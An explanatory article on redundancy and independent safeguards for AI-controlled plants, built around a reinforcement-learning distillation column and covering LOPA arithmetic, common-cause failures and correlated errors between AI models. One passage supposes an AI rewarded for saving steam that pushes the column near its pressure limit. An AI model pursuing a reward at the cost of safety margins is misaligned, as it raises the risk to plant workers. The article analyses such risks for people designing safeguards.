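# Safety redundancy when AI runs critical systems: independent safeguards, simple devices and human fallback

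## What redundancy means when AI takes over a function

In safety engineering, redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that a single failure does not stop it. Airliners carry several flight computers, hospitals keep generators for power cuts, and chemical plants have automatic shutdown systems to back up the people and computers that run the plant. When artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a function from a person or a conventional controller, it may do the job better but leave the system with fewer ways to catch a mistake. "Autonomous redundancy" has no settled definition. Here it means that every function an AI performs has at least one other way to be performed, or a way to stop safely without the AI.

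Safety, which means that the system harms no one, needs to be treated separately from availability, which means that the service keeps running. Safety is also a matter of degree. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe once the risk falls below what society tolerates in that setting. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) loosely distinguishes reliability, which concerns how often a system fails, from safety, which concerns whether it fails in a safe way. A plant that shuts itself down every week for no reason may be perfectly safe but too unreliable to be of much use.

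### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A distillation column is a tall heated vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored, describes a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Most of the process ran automatically, but the automation could not handle two valves. Changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance between a steady liquid level and the best use of waste heat, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

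Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and JSR, which then owned the plant, gave control of the two valves to a reinforcement learning program, an AI that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program trained on a simulator. Engineers checked its proposals against past and live plant data, and for six months operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI then set the valves itself continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022), in a joint announcement with JSR, reported that the products were good enough to ship and that "only monitoring was needed". A year later, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the system, and reported that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control.

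The companies kept existing interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold, and other safety functions active. The AI worked through the plant's ordinary control system, which operates alongside emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in his conference talk. He said alarms stayed on, fixed rules limited the AI's actions and operators could switch it off.

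A case record from FDMA, Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, describes the design at an earlier stage, when operators still approved each setting. The engineers confined the AI's output to the permitted safe range and kept interlocks and alarms independent of the AI. The record uses nearly the same diagram for several plants, so it documents a common pattern more than the wiring of this column. None of these accounts mentions a relief valve on the column, but pressure vessels of this sort normally have one. The example from here on therefore assumes an AI controlling the column, backed by an operator, an automatic shutdown system and a mechanical relief valve.

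Nearly all of this comes from the companies or from coverage that Yokogawa paid for. It is fair evidence that the AI could run the two valves, but weak evidence about whether the backups would have worked, because nobody had to take over during the 35 days.

### The terms, applied to the column

Suppose the AI lets in more heat than the column can shed. Vapour accumulates and the pressure climbs. An alarm sounds, and the operator can switch the AI off and close the steam valve. If the operator does nothing, the shutdown system cuts off the steam at a fixed pressure. If the steam keeps flowing, the relief valve opens once the pressure overcomes the spring holding it shut, and vapour escapes to a flare or another safe outlet.

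Limiting the pressure is a safety function, which is an action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular danger arises. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. For the column, that means the heat is off and the pressure is low. The people and devices that perform a safety function are called safeguards, and here they are the operator, the shutdown system and the relief valve. An open relief valve prevents a burst but does not by itself bring the column to a safe state, because the heat stays on until a person or another device cuts it.

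The column has redundancy because it has three safeguards for one function. A glossary hosted by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, defines redundancy as the provision of alternative components, "identical or diverse", any one of which can do the job whatever has happened to the others. A second pressure sensor of the same make helps if the first one's wire breaks, but not if the same deposit clogs both. Diversity means building the redundant components differently, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the usual example of a car that combines cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser), each with its own weaknesses.

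Plain duplication protects even less against failures in learned software, because two copies of one trained model will make the same mistake on the same input. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on backups for autonomous systems, argues for this reason that redundancy should come from different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

Engineers make safeguards diverse in the hope that they will also be independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a car with three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, in which any two can outvote the third. The paper calls the channels "(mostly) independent". The qualification is apt because each channel also uses the car's own speed to calculate a safe distance. If all three take that speed from a single sensor, one wrong reading spoils all three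 results.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. Suppose one pressure sensor on the column feeds the AI, the alarm and the shutdown system, and it sticks at a normal reading. The AI keeps heating, no alarm sounds, the operator's screen looks fine, and the shutdown system never trips. Only the relief valve still works, because the pressure in the column opens it directly.

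Degraded operation means running at lower speed, volume or quality while part of the system is unavailable. If the Yokkaichi staff switched the AI off and went back to adjusting the valves by hand, the column could keep making butadiene without endangering anyone, but it would use more steam. Losing the 40 percent saving would raise the steam use it applied to by about two-thirds.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

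Cutting the heat is an easy way to make the column safe, though it loses some production. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, describe other systems with this property, such as railway signalling, which sets signals to "stop" when it detects a fault, and the trip systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers call such designs fail-safe.

An aircraft in flight has no safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain without causing harm, that it can reach by switching off its flight controls. The nearest safe state is on a runway, and something has to fly the aircraft there. Engineers call a system fail-operational when it keeps working after a failure. The National Academies give electronic flight control as an example of the most demanding of the four levels engineers use to grade safety systems. A ventilator that breathes for a patient also can't be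 safely switched off, at least until a nurse arrives with a hand pump.

Many systems fall between these cases. Mobility Engineering's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) describes two traditional ways to handle failure on spacecraft: a "safe mode", in which the craft minimises damage to itself while people on the ground work out a solution, and redundant equipment, such as spare thrusters, that keeps it operating. A reactor needs both at once, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and the cooling has to keep running. An automated car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. A power grid can shut down without damaging its equipment but still harm the people who depend on it.

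How good a backup has to be depends on whether stopping is safe. Where it is, the backup can be much simpler than the AI. A valve can shut off the steam to a butadiene column without any model of the chemistry, although a faulty sensor reading will also make it shut off the steam when nothing is wrong, and the plant will lose operating time. Where stopping is unsafe, the backup must do the AI's job, perhaps badly, until the system reaches a place where it can safely stop. If no simpler controller or person could do that job, losing the AI might only idle the column, but on an aircraft it would put the passengers' lives at risk.

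### Three kinds of backup, and how they disappear

The safeguards on the column are examples of three kinds of backup used across industries. The shutdown system is a technical safeguard, with sensors, logic and a way to act on the plant. The relief valve is a simple physical device with no software that can fail. The operator is the human fallback, who can take over when the AI fails or when people no longer trust it. Using AI can weaken all three without anyone intending it.

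A simple device can go because it looks unnecessary. The staff at Yokkaichi run the AI so that it holds the liquid level within about 5 percent of its target. After some years of such steadiness, an engineer who designs the next column may see little reason to pay for a separate device against a disturbance that hardly ever comes. But the record of few disturbances belongs to the AI when it works, and the device is there for when it does not. Nothing suggests that anyone at Yokkaichi has reasoned this way. Winther and Fredriksen describe a similar pull in car design. A modern car already has cameras and AI that build up a picture of the road, and they find it "undoubtedly tempting" to let the same AI keep the car in its lane and prevent collisions. Simpler means could do both, in their view: a cable under the road that sensors on the car can follow, and radar or lidar with a few fixed rules.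 (The cable would require digging up a great many roads, and the authors admit that their example is simplified.)

More often, a technical safeguard stays in place but loses its independence. An AI needs good measurements, and the best instrument on a vessel may be the one that serves the shutdown system. Connecting the AI to it saves the cost of another sensor. The shutdown system still appears on every drawing, but one stuck sensor can now defeat both it and the AI. A failure in a shared power supply or network can do the same. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from six other countries, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of adding AI to operational technology, the computers and devices that sense or control physical equipment. The guidance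 also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

Human fallback disappears with the least notice, because AI is installed partly to relieve operators of work. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the Yokkaichi column had required manual intervention around the clock, and that once AI took over, "the operator did not need to do anything". The FDMA record lists a reduction in round-the-clock staffing among the benefits. In these accounts, operators stopped running the two valves by hand because they no longer needed to, not because anyone decided to end the practice. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

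However, the plant's managers complained that experienced operators were retiring with too few people to replace them, so the plant was already losing its human backup and would have done so without the AI. Staff can also learn from the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they pick up new know-how from watching it make valve movements no human would have thought of.

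The same staff say that if something goes wrong, they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation through the control system. That is probably right for most of the column, but normal operation of the two valves used to mean a skilled person adjusting them every 15 minutes. During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI. They were evidently watching it closely, but they also seem to have been unsure that the decision was theirs.

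### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen, researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, distinguish "safe AI", where engineers show that the AI itself will not cause harm, from "safe use of AI", where engineers design the whole system so that the AI's errors do not cause harm. They think that much current research aims at the first, trying to make the AI so dependable that backups hardly matter, and that this is often the wrong target.

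Their case against relying on safe AI starts with the difficulty of proving that an AI is safe. An AI that performs a safety function has to meet the standard for any safety-critical software, and software researchers showed in the early 1990s that testing alone cannot prove that software meets it. Engineers therefore have to look inside the AI or constrain it. They can restrict themselves to techniques simple enough to verify, control what the AI learns during training, or check each output against rules and discard any that break them. Each option gives up some of the AI's ability. A rule-based check will reject an unusual action even when it is better than anything a conventional controller would do, and unusual valve movements were part of the AI's appeal at Yokkaichi.

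Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways of adding AI to an existing system. In the one they prefer, an independent safety function already backs up the controls, as the shutdown system does on the column. The engineers keep the old controller and add a monitor, which tracks the state of the process and selects, in every cycle of the control loop, whether the AI or the old controller acts next. If the AI starts to move the process towards trouble, the old controller takes over before the shutdown system has to trip. If that fails too, the shutdown system stops the plant. In this sense, they say, AI in safety-critical systems is often more a reliability problem than a safety problem, because its errors lead to lost production while the safety function protects people. For safety, the engineers need to show only that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. The AI can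 even keep learning while in use, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works internally.

In the other arrangement, there is no independent safety function, so the monitor and the old controller must protect people as well as production. Engineers then have to establish that the monitor detects trouble and hands over in time, that the old controller can avoid an unsafe state whatever condition the process is in when it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Whether this is feasible depends largely on how fast the process can change. A large vessel that warms over minutes leaves time to switch, but many other processes don't.

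The paper presents an argument but no experiment. The argument is persuasive for a plant like the column but less secure elsewhere. If an AI keeps triggering the shutdown system, that system has more chances to fail, so a bad enough reliability problem becomes a safety problem. Winther and Fredriksen guard against this by starting from a controller that seldom triggers a shutdown. In an aircraft, or any other system that cannot stop, losing the function is itself dangerous, so reliability and safety are almost the same. Winther and Fredriksen also concede that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, including automated driving.

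They also leave people out of the scope of their analysis. That matters for the Yokkaichi column, which resembles their preferred arrangement except that the old controller for the two valves the AI took over was a person.

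## How much protection independent layers give

Engineers in the process industries use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to estimate how much protection they get from a set of safeguards, such as the column's operator, shutdown system and relief valve. They estimate how often a dangerous event will start, reduce that figure for each safeguard that could stop it, and check whether accidents would then be rare enough.

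British regulators and fuel companies turned to the method after December 2005, when a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed for about 26 minutes and the vapour cloud exploded. Their joint 2009 guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, sets out the rules in detail.

### The calculation, step by step

The analysts begin with one kind of accident and decide how often they could tolerate it. Under the guidance, an explosion that would kill between two and ten people is "broadly acceptable" if its frequency is below one in a million per year. If the frequency is between that and one in 10,000 per year, the company has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

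Next they list the initiating events, the failures and mistakes that would lead to the accident if nothing stopped them, and estimate how often each occurs. For equipment, the frequency is its rate of dangerous failure. For a human mistake, it is the number of times a year someone does the task multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong. An operator who fills a tank 100 times a year and makes a mistake once in 1,000 fills causes 0.1 initiating events a year.

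Each layer then gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant calls on it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pressure in the column starts to run away once in ten years, that the operator fails to stop it one time in 10, and that the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. The accident frequency is the product:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

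The vessel would burst about once in a million years, which matches the target. Analysts may also multiply this rate by the chance that the vapour ignites and that someone is nearby. The example leaves those factors out, so an "accident" here means a burst vessel, whether or not it hurts anyone.

If the result is too high, engineers can use the gap between it and the target to work out how reliable an extra safeguard must be. Without its shutdown system, the column would burst once in 10,000 years, so a new system would have to fail no more than once in 100 demands to reach the target. *Cyber LOPA* (2020), a paper on combining safety and security analysis, describes engineers specifying a new shutdown function this way.

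The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. The figure for the shutdown system should be the chance that it fails when the operator has already failed. Analysts rarely know that number, so they use the system's ordinary failure probability and assume the two are the same.

### What counts as a layer

A safeguard has to pass three tests in the guidance before an analyst can count it: it must be effective, independent and auditable.

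An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from any other layer, so an alarm alone does not qualify. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, report that inspectors found many analyses from British fuel companies that listed a sensor and an alarm as a layer but did not say how anyone would respond or what would stop the flow of fuel. On the column, the operator's layer consists of a sensor, an alarm, a person and a steam valve, and the figure of 0.1 has to cover the failure of any of them.

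A layer is auditable if the company can keep checking its performance. For example, technicians can test a valve. For people, the guidance suggests using training records and observing emergency exercises.

An independent layer shares no component with another layer or with the initiating event. If the operator and the shutdown system close the same steam valve, the simplest version of the method counts them as one layer. A more detailed version allows some sharing if the common part fails much less often than the rest of the layers. Chambers and Pearson warn that companies could find this hard to demonstrate.

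This test also stops analysts from counting an AI controller as protection against its own mistakes. Suppose the AI notices and corrects rising pressure nine times out of ten, so an analyst enters it as a fourth layer that fails one time in ten. The calculated rate is now one burst in ten million years. But if the pressure is rising because the AI has misjudged the state of the column, the same AI with the same measurements will probably go on misjudging it. Its chance of failing in those events is close to 1, so the fourth layer adds almost no protection. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, gives the general principle in the essay *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026): "the control function should not be its own final protection layer".

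The AI might still count as protection against an event it did not cause, such as a failed cooling pump, but the guidance lets an ordinary control system reduce the accident frequency by a factor of ten at most. Analysts must also assume that such a system fails dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours, or about once every 11 years, however good its record, unless the company designs and runs the whole system to the standard for safety systems. This is because companies may change ordinary control software without the strict checks that apply to safety systems. An analyst therefore could not put the rate of the AI's own failures much below the 0.1 events a year in the example, even if the AI had run smoothly for years.

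### When layers share a sensor

Now suppose that one pressure sensor feeds both the operator's alarm and the shutdown system, and that there is a 0.005 chance of its being stuck when the pressure rises. This is on top of the failures already included in the figures of 0.1 and 0.01. The operator and the shutdown system both fail if the sensor is stuck, or if it works and each of them fails separately:

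0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.006

Without the shared sensor the figure was 0.001, so sharing the sensor raises the accident frequency about sixfold, to six in a million per year. Sensor failures account for about five-sixths of these accidents, even though the sensor is more reliable than either of the layers that depend on it.

Sharing a sensor also changes which improvements are worth paying for. Making the shutdown system ten times as reliable would only reduce the frequency from 6 to about 5.1 in a million, because a stuck sensor would still defeat it. Giving the shutdown system its own sensor of the same quality would reduce the frequency to about 1.6 in a million, if the two sensors fail independently.

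The result is much worse if the AI also uses that sensor, because a stuck reading can then start the event and leave only the relief valve to stop it. If one dangerous event in ten begins this way, or 0.01 a year, these events alone would burst the vessel once in 10,000 years, 100 times as often as originally estimated. For fuel tanks, Chambers and Pearson do not let a company count an alarm as protection if it depends on the same level gauge whose failure starts the event.

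### Identical channels and the beta factor

Plants often install two identical channels for one function, either of which can cut off the steam. Engineers estimate how much the second one adds with the beta-factor model, which splits each channel's failures into a fraction β (beta) that strikes both channels from a common cause and a remainder that strikes one alone. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

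βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two channels each fail once in 100 demands, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both, the pair fails about once in 900 demands. The shared cause contributes a probability of 0.001, and two separate failures contribute 0.000081. Fully independent channels would fail together once in 10,000 demands. Adding a third identical channel would improve the figure only to about once in 1,000, because in this model the shared cause disables all three.

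The value of β therefore matters more than the number of copies. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated it from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They reviewed the failure descriptions with staff and classified each failure as independent or shared. They suggest values from 11 percent for relief valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, compared with 5 to 7 percent in a 2013 handbook. For pressure sensors and similar instruments, they suggest 15 percent instead of 6. If each channel fails one time in 100, raising β from 6 to 15 percent means a pair fails about once in 640 demands instead of once in 1,450. These averages are only a rough guide to any one plant, because the installations differed a great deal and some had no shared failures for certain equipment.

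Repeating a measurement with learned software can raise the same problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that confirms a sign when its detector finds it in enough of a series of images. Suppose the detector misses a sign in one image out of ten. If the misses are independent, it will miss a sign in three images in a row only once in 1,000 times. But the paper's worst case is a detector that fails consistently on a given input. If all the misses are like this, the system overlooks one sign in ten however many images it takes. Two differently built models, or a model and a person, may do better, but engineers have to measure how often they fail together.

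Extra channels can also reduce availability. If either of two channels can stop the plant, false shutdowns roughly double. Requiring both channels to agree makes false shutdowns rare, but then the safeguard fails if either channel fails. If each channel fails one time in 100, the safeguard fails nearly one time in 50.

### How AI changes the demand on safeguards

An AI can make accidents more frequent without damaging any safeguard. Suppose it is rewarded for saving steam, and the column uses least steam when it runs close to its pressure limit. If running it there raises the frequency of dangerous events from once in ten years to once a year, the chance of an accident also rises tenfold, to one in 100,000 per year. An inspector who tested the operator, the shutdown system and the relief valve would find that they all worked as well as before.

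An AI can also lower the demand rate, since the safeguards should be needed less often if it controls the column more steadily than people did. The companies at Yokkaichi report steady levels and lower steam use, but neither result shows how often the pressure comes near its limit. A plant can find out by counting alarms and shutdowns before and after it installs an AI. These are far more common than accidents, so they will show a change in the demand rate much sooner.

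Koelemij describes how the margin could shrink slowly through small changes in the controller's targets that each look reasonable. He also mentions delayed maintenance and altered alarm priorities, which could weaken the safeguards too. His main concern is an attacker who tampers with the AI, although a poorly chosen reward could have similar effects. If dangerous events became ten times as frequent and poor alarms caused the operator to miss half of them instead of a tenth, accidents would become 50 times as frequent.

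### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how often they may fail. It has four safety integrity levels, and each allows a tenth as many failures as the one below.

| Level | Chance of failure on demand, for a function needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or continuously |
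|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The column's shutdown system, which fails one time in 100, is at the boundary between levels 1 and 2. If the AI raised the rate of dangerous events above one a year, the system would have to meet a limit on failures per hour instead. The scheme doesn't cover the relief valve, which has no electronics.

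The levels mean something different for software. Valves and sensors wear out at rates engineers can measure, but a program fails in situations its developers handled incorrectly. As *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains, developers meet higher levels for software by using more rigorous methods to build it. A program's level therefore reflects how carefully it was built, which is only indirect evidence of how often it will fail.

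*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, compares the hourly limits with the 80 to 99 percent accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and concludes that AI falls short. The comparison is loose, because accuracy measures correct answers per decision while the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. A detector that makes one decision a second with 99 percent accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. Even if only one error in a million were dangerous, the detector would not meet level 1.

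### Test intervals and failure-free trials

A shutdown valve that has jammed open looks the same as one that works. Hauge and colleagues note that such failures typically come to light only in a test or when the device is needed. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ (lambda) per year and technicians test the device every T years, each failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. A valve that jams once in 50 years and is tested every year fails about one time in 100 when needed. If technicians test it only every five years, it fails about one time in 20. If that valve accounts for most of the shutdown system's failures, accidents on the column become about five times as frequent.

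More frequent testing improves safety but may mean stopping the plant more often. Real emergencies also reveal hidden failures, so if an AI makes emergencies rare, staff have fewer chances to find those failures and scheduled tests become more important. Operators are harder to test than valves. Chambers (2016), in a presentation from the British regulator's laboratory, points out that it is difficult to establish whether operators remain as reliable as the analysis first assumed.

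The number of tests also limits how low a failure rate engineers can claim for a safeguard or a controller. If a device fails with probability p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance drops to 5 percent when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. They need about 300 such trials to claim a rate below one in 100, and about 3,000 for one in 1,000.

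The same rule works for time in operation. The AI at Yokkaichi ran for 35 days in its trial. If it caused no dangerous event in that time, the trial supports a claim of fewer than 3/35 events a day, or about 31 a year. The true rate is probably much lower, but the trial alone cannot show that. To support the 0.1 events a year in the example, the column would have to run for 30 years without a dangerous event. Supporting even the least strict hourly limit for level 4 would take 300 million hours without one, or about 34,000 years.

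All this assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the device stays the same. Retraining an AI changes the device, so earlier trials no longer count in full. If an AI always fails on one rare input, no number of trials without that input will reveal the problem.

Splitting protection between layers makes its reliability much easier to test. The column's three safeguards fail one time in 10, 100 and 100, which would take about 30, 300 and 300 trials without a failure to show, or 630 in total. If the safeguards fail independently, a single safeguard would have to fail only once in 100,000 demands to match all three together, and showing that would take about 300,000 trials. But the 630 trials test each layer separately, so they don't show whether the layers fail independently.

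### Are the numbers guesses?

The main criticism of layer of protection analysis is that its results look precise but come from poor inputs. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that British fuel companies had submitted to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The most common problem across the 15 was using values from tables in a standard without enough reason to think they fitted the site. Estimates of how often dangerous events would start ranged from about 0.0002 to 12 a year, though differences in the fuels and how sites handled them may explain part of this range. Many analyses also appeared to give separate credit to layers that shared a level sensor or controller, and only one included a check of how far its conclusion depended on an uncertain input.

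Later analyses had similar faults. Chambers and Pearson describe one in which a second operator checked the first operator's reading of a tank level. The analysts assumed that each would err once in 1,000 times and multiplied the figures to get one in a million, although people who work together at the same site are unlikely to err independently. An engineer at another company did not know where its error probabilities came from but knew that it had always used them.

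Defenders reply that the method aims only at a rough answer. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* says it gives an order-of-magnitude estimate "with fairly reproducible results". Since each safety integrity level covers a factor of ten, an estimate wrong by a factor of two or three will often lead to the same choice of safeguard. The British review gives this some support. Despite their poor inputs, 11 of the 15 analyses recommended a safety system built to one of the integrity levels, and Chambers and colleagues thought companies were generally right to improve their protection. But the starting figures varied by a factor of 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with "fairly reproducible" results, even allowing for differences between sites.

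Defenders can also point to better data, such as the *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), which gives failure rates and beta factors for safety equipment based on field experience. The British guidance recommends a plant's own records over other data, with a warning that manufacturers' figures may come from ideal conditions. Chambers and Pearson say analysts should use cautious values where evidence is missing.

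This reply works better for valves and sensors than for AI. Many plants use the same types of valve for decades, but a newly trained controller has no such history. Until it does, the cautious course is to assume the AI will cause dangerous events fairly often and check whether the other layers are enough. If the analysts assume one event a year from the AI, the column misses its target by a factor of ten. The plant then needs either another independent layer that works at least nine times out of ten or an improvement to an existing layer so that it fails a tenth as often as before.

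## Whether AI systems, software and people fail independently

The extra layer that guards a plant against its AI could be a conventional program, a second AI that checks the first, or a person. Engineers can multiply its failure probability by those of the other layers only if it fails independently of them. Researchers tested whether ordinary software has that independence in the 1980s, and more recently whether AI models do.

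### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming adds redundancy to software by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a Pascal program from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that examines radar points and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because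 a shared set could have filtered out faults that the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255. That difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. On more than half of the 1,255 inputs, at least three programs failed, and on two inputs, eight did.

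Students who had never met made some of the same mistakes in their programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. That fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so a shared mistake does not always cause many shared failures. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Experience did not help much, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several faults in common with others.

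The experiment covered one small task, and none of the programs was longer than about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that the method is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the work, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

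### Why some inputs defeat everyone

The students' programs could fail together even without copying. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Let θ (theta) be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a newly written version will fail on it. Averaged over all inputs, θ is the failure probability of a single version. Two versions written separately both fail on a given input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is therefore the average of θ², which equals

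(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. Because a variance cannot be negative, two such versions fail together, on average, at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes in its account of the theory that the problem gets worse as difficulty varies more.

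Suppose 90 percent of inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01, and 10 percent are hard, with a failure probability of 0.5. Then:

- one version fails: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059
- both fail, if independent: 0.059² ≈ 0.0035
- both actually fail: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025

The two versions fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent, nearly always on hard inputs. Testing the second version alone would show a 6 percent failure rate. But it fails 43 percent of the time when the first version has failed, because the input is then probably a hard one.

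In this example, adding a third version and taking a vote only reduces the failure rate from 5.9 percent to 5.0 percent, because at least two of the three versions still fail on half of the hard inputs. Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60 percent of versions would fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it about 65 percent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee derived a condition for when several versions are better than one.

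Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions built by different methods, each of which can find different inputs hard. If the two methods have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the chance that both versions fail is

(mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second method has the same failure rates as the first but finds a completely different tenth of the inputs hard. Both versions then fail together on about 0.0011 of inputs, less than a third of the rate expected if they failed independently.

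Engineers therefore gain most from combining safeguards with different weaknesses, such as the AI and the column's relief valve. An unusual mixture of vapours might mislead the AI's learned model but has no effect on the valve's spring, and corrosion can jam the valve without affecting the model.

### The same task for AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and test programs. They paired 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs. The 48 that passed a 200-case acceptance test were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

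A breakdown by The Shape of Code suggests that this gap is not as mild as it looks next to the tenfold one of 1986. Among the Pascal programs alone, 426 inputs caused joint failures, where independence predicted 6. The Python and Rust programs each had 424. Only 429 inputs caused joint failures in total, so at least 416 of them must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. Switching languages therefore did almost nothing to stop programs from failing on the same inputs.

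Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of the 48 programs and found that the average number of failures dropped from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful, and removing two-thirds of failures is worthwhile when AI makes extra versions so cheap. But if the failures had been independent, an average trio would have failed less than once in the million tests. About two-thirds of the trios never failed, though this is partly because some of the individual programs were so good, and a trio with two members that are always right always has a correct majority.

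The two teams disagree about where shared faults come from. Ron and colleagues trace many of them to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. This may be because the students could email questions about anything unclear, and the researchers sent everyone the answer if a question exposed a general flaw. A specification can be a common cause of failure, just as a shared sensor can. If engineers give an AI controller and its AI monitor the same wrong description of a safe pressure, both will enforce it.

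### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Those agents wrote programs that ran without AI. When an AI model makes the decisions itself, engineers need to know whether a different model would catch its errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the smaller one, Helm, which had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33 percent. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

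This weakens a common safeguard that runs two models and raises an alarm if they disagree. When both are wrong, the alarm goes off only if their wrong answers differ. At the Helm rate, the safeguard would miss 60 percent of these double errors instead of a third.

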